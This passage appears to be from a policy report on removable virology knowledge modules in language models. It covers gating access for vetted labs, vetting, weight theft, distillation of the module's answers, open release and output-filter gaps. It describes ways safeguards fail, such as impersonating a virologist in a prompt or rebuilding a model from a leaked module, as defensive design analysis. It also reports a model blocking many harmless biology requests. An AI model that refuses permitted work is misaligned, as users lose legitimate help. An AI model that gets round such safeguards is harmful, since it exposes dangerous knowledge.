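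An example with invented numbers shows how much web search could offset the removal of knowledge. Suppose an attacker's task has ten independent steps, and a model with the relevant knowledge gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task 35% of the time. Without the knowledge, its accuracy falls to 50% per step, and it completes the task 0.1% of the time. If searching the web raises its accuracy to 80% per step, it succeeds 11% of the time. Removal still cuts the attacker's chance of success by about two-thirds, but that chance is more than a hundred times higher than it would be without search.

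A company that runs the agent itself can screen the pages the search tool returns or block some sites. It can't do this for an open-weight model, because attackers can connect their own search tools. For agents with web access, then, removing knowledge mainly helps by making an attack slower and more visible, and this depends on the company controlling the tools.

### A laboratory that needs virology

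Anthropic gives a vetted biosecurity laboratory as an example of a customer that should have access to advanced virology knowledge when others don't. A company that offers a model with GRAM's four modules to both the laboratory and the public could turn on only the virology module for the laboratory and none for the public. Roland and colleagues connect such arrangements to the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions that a task requires. Under this principle, the laboratory wouldn't get the cybersecurity module because it doesn't need it.

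The company's servers should use the customer's account record to switch the module on or off before the model reads the request, so that no prompt can turn it on. If the model instead relied on a statement in its instructions that the user is a virologist, an impostor could imitate that statement.

The company can serve both groups from the same machines or keep the virology module on separate ones. Sharing machines is cheaper, especially if only a few laboratories need the module. Roland and colleagues point out that running a separate model for each group is inefficient when some models get little use. But on shared machines, a software error in the permission check could expose the module to everyone. For a subject as dangerous as virology, keeping the module off the public machines seems worth the extra cost.

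If the laboratory fine-tunes the model on its own virology data, some of that knowledge may end up in the shared weights, where switching off the module would not remove it. The company can freeze the shared weights during fine-tuning or restrict the fine-tuned copy to that laboratory.

A company could also give the laboratory what it needs in a simpler way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one filtered model and letting it consult a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to use material it is given, which also makes removal less effective against attackers. A database is easier to update than a module, and the company can withdraw a single document or record which documents a customer used. A module may be better for work that depends on familiarity with the whole field, because the model doesn't have to find the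 right document first. Comparing the two on real laboratory tasks would help a developer decide whether the modules are worth building.

### Deciding who gets the module

Vetting has to establish that the customer is a real laboratory, that its work requires virology, and that it controls who can use the account. Companies already vet customers before loosening output filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. Approved customers get Anthropic's most capable models with classifiers that block less, while its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. With removable modules, a company could keep much of this application process and change the weights as well as the filter for approved customers.

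Credentials don't reliably show what someone intends. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily, without any legal rules for such situations. Scientists like these might pass a check of their qualifications, although research that could support a weapon doesn't prove that anyone meant to make one.

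The laboratory's version should therefore keep refusal training and an output filter, set to allow legitimate virology but still block requests with no plausible research purpose. Removal provides no protection against misuse by these users, because the company has given them the knowledge. Anyone who stole an account would have the same access. The company can reduce the harm by limiting how much each account can use the module, keeping records, and turning the module off when a project ends.

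### Protecting the module's weights

A thief who copies the complete model gets every module, including any that were switched off. If the virology module is stored separately and loaded only on the machines that serve approved laboratories, stealing the public version doesn't expose it. The module may be easier to steal than the full model because it is much smaller. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM models, each module had 49.2 million parameters, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

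A laboratory with confidential work might ask to run the model on its own computers. It would then hold the weights, and the company would depend on the laboratory's security and on every employee with access. Keeping the module on the company's machines avoids this but requires the laboratory to send its data to the company.

The module's answers also need protection. An approved user could train another model on a large number of them, and that model would gain some of the knowledge even though no weights were stolen. Limits on use slow this down, but the company can't fully prevent it while still letting the laboratory do its work.

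### Publishing the model without the module

If the company wants to publish the rest of the model as an open-weight release, it has to delete the module's weights from the files and keep other versions of the files, such as training backups, private.

AISI notes that developers have sometimes justified releasing weights by pointing to data filtering. A company could make the same argument for a deleted module, but the evidence is limited to small retraining attacks. A release is also permanent, because the company can't recall downloaded copies.

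The company should therefore attack its own model before publishing it, both by fine-tuning it and by giving it search tools. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* gives an example from August 2025. The researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" level of biological risk.

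This is closer to a real attack than measuring loss after a short retraining run. The company could run the same attack on the model with the module deleted, the complete model, and a model trained on filtered data. If the model with the deleted module is still far less capable than the complete one after the attack, deletion has made the release safer. The model could still be too dangerous to publish, depending on what attackers can already get elsewhere.

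Publishing the rest of the model also makes theft of the module more serious. If all the weights are private, a thief needs both the module and the shared weights it was trained with. After an open release, anyone can get the shared weights, so someone with only a leaked module could rebuild the complete model, and the company couldn't switch that copy off.

### The users who are left out

Many people with good reasons to ask about virology will never go through vetting, including students, doctors, journalists and researchers at small institutions without a security office. Removing the module gives them less help with virology. They may also get less help with neighbouring subjects such as medicine and cell biology, because the model's knowledge of those subjects is entangled with its knowledge of virology.

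Output filters cause similar losses, but a company can adjust them more easily. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85% because too many of them were harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If a module holds too much harmless biology, a company can't make such a fine adjustment. It can turn the module on for more people or reduce its strength, but either change makes dangerous knowledge available along with the harmless knowledge. Separating the two more precisely would take further training.

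Unvetted users can still get help with material they supply, which an outright block on the subject would prevent. For example, a student can give the model a virology textbook chapter and ask for an explanation, because removal doesn't stop the model from reading it, and a well-adjusted output filter could allow this. However, the student can't rely on the model's own knowledge to notice an error in the chapter.

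With the module deleted, the model may still answer virology questions and get them wrong. A filter can display a notice when it blocks a request, but deleting a module doesn't train the model to recognise questions it can no longer answer reliably. For a doctor, a confident mistake could be worse than a refusal. The company would need to train the public version to tell users that its knowledge of virology is limited, then test whether it does so on ordinary medical questions.

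### What developers do now

Anthropic says none of its production models uses GRAM. Data filtering is more common. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the filtering provides.

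Decisions about releasing models still depend heavily on output filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he writes that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Removable modules might make such a decision easier, since weak classifiers would matter less if the public version had less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

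An output filter also protects only where the company remembers to run it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months in one channel, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors. The same mistake would have exposed less if those contractors had been using a model without its virology module. That version would have had to be the default, though, because a company can also forget to switch off a module.
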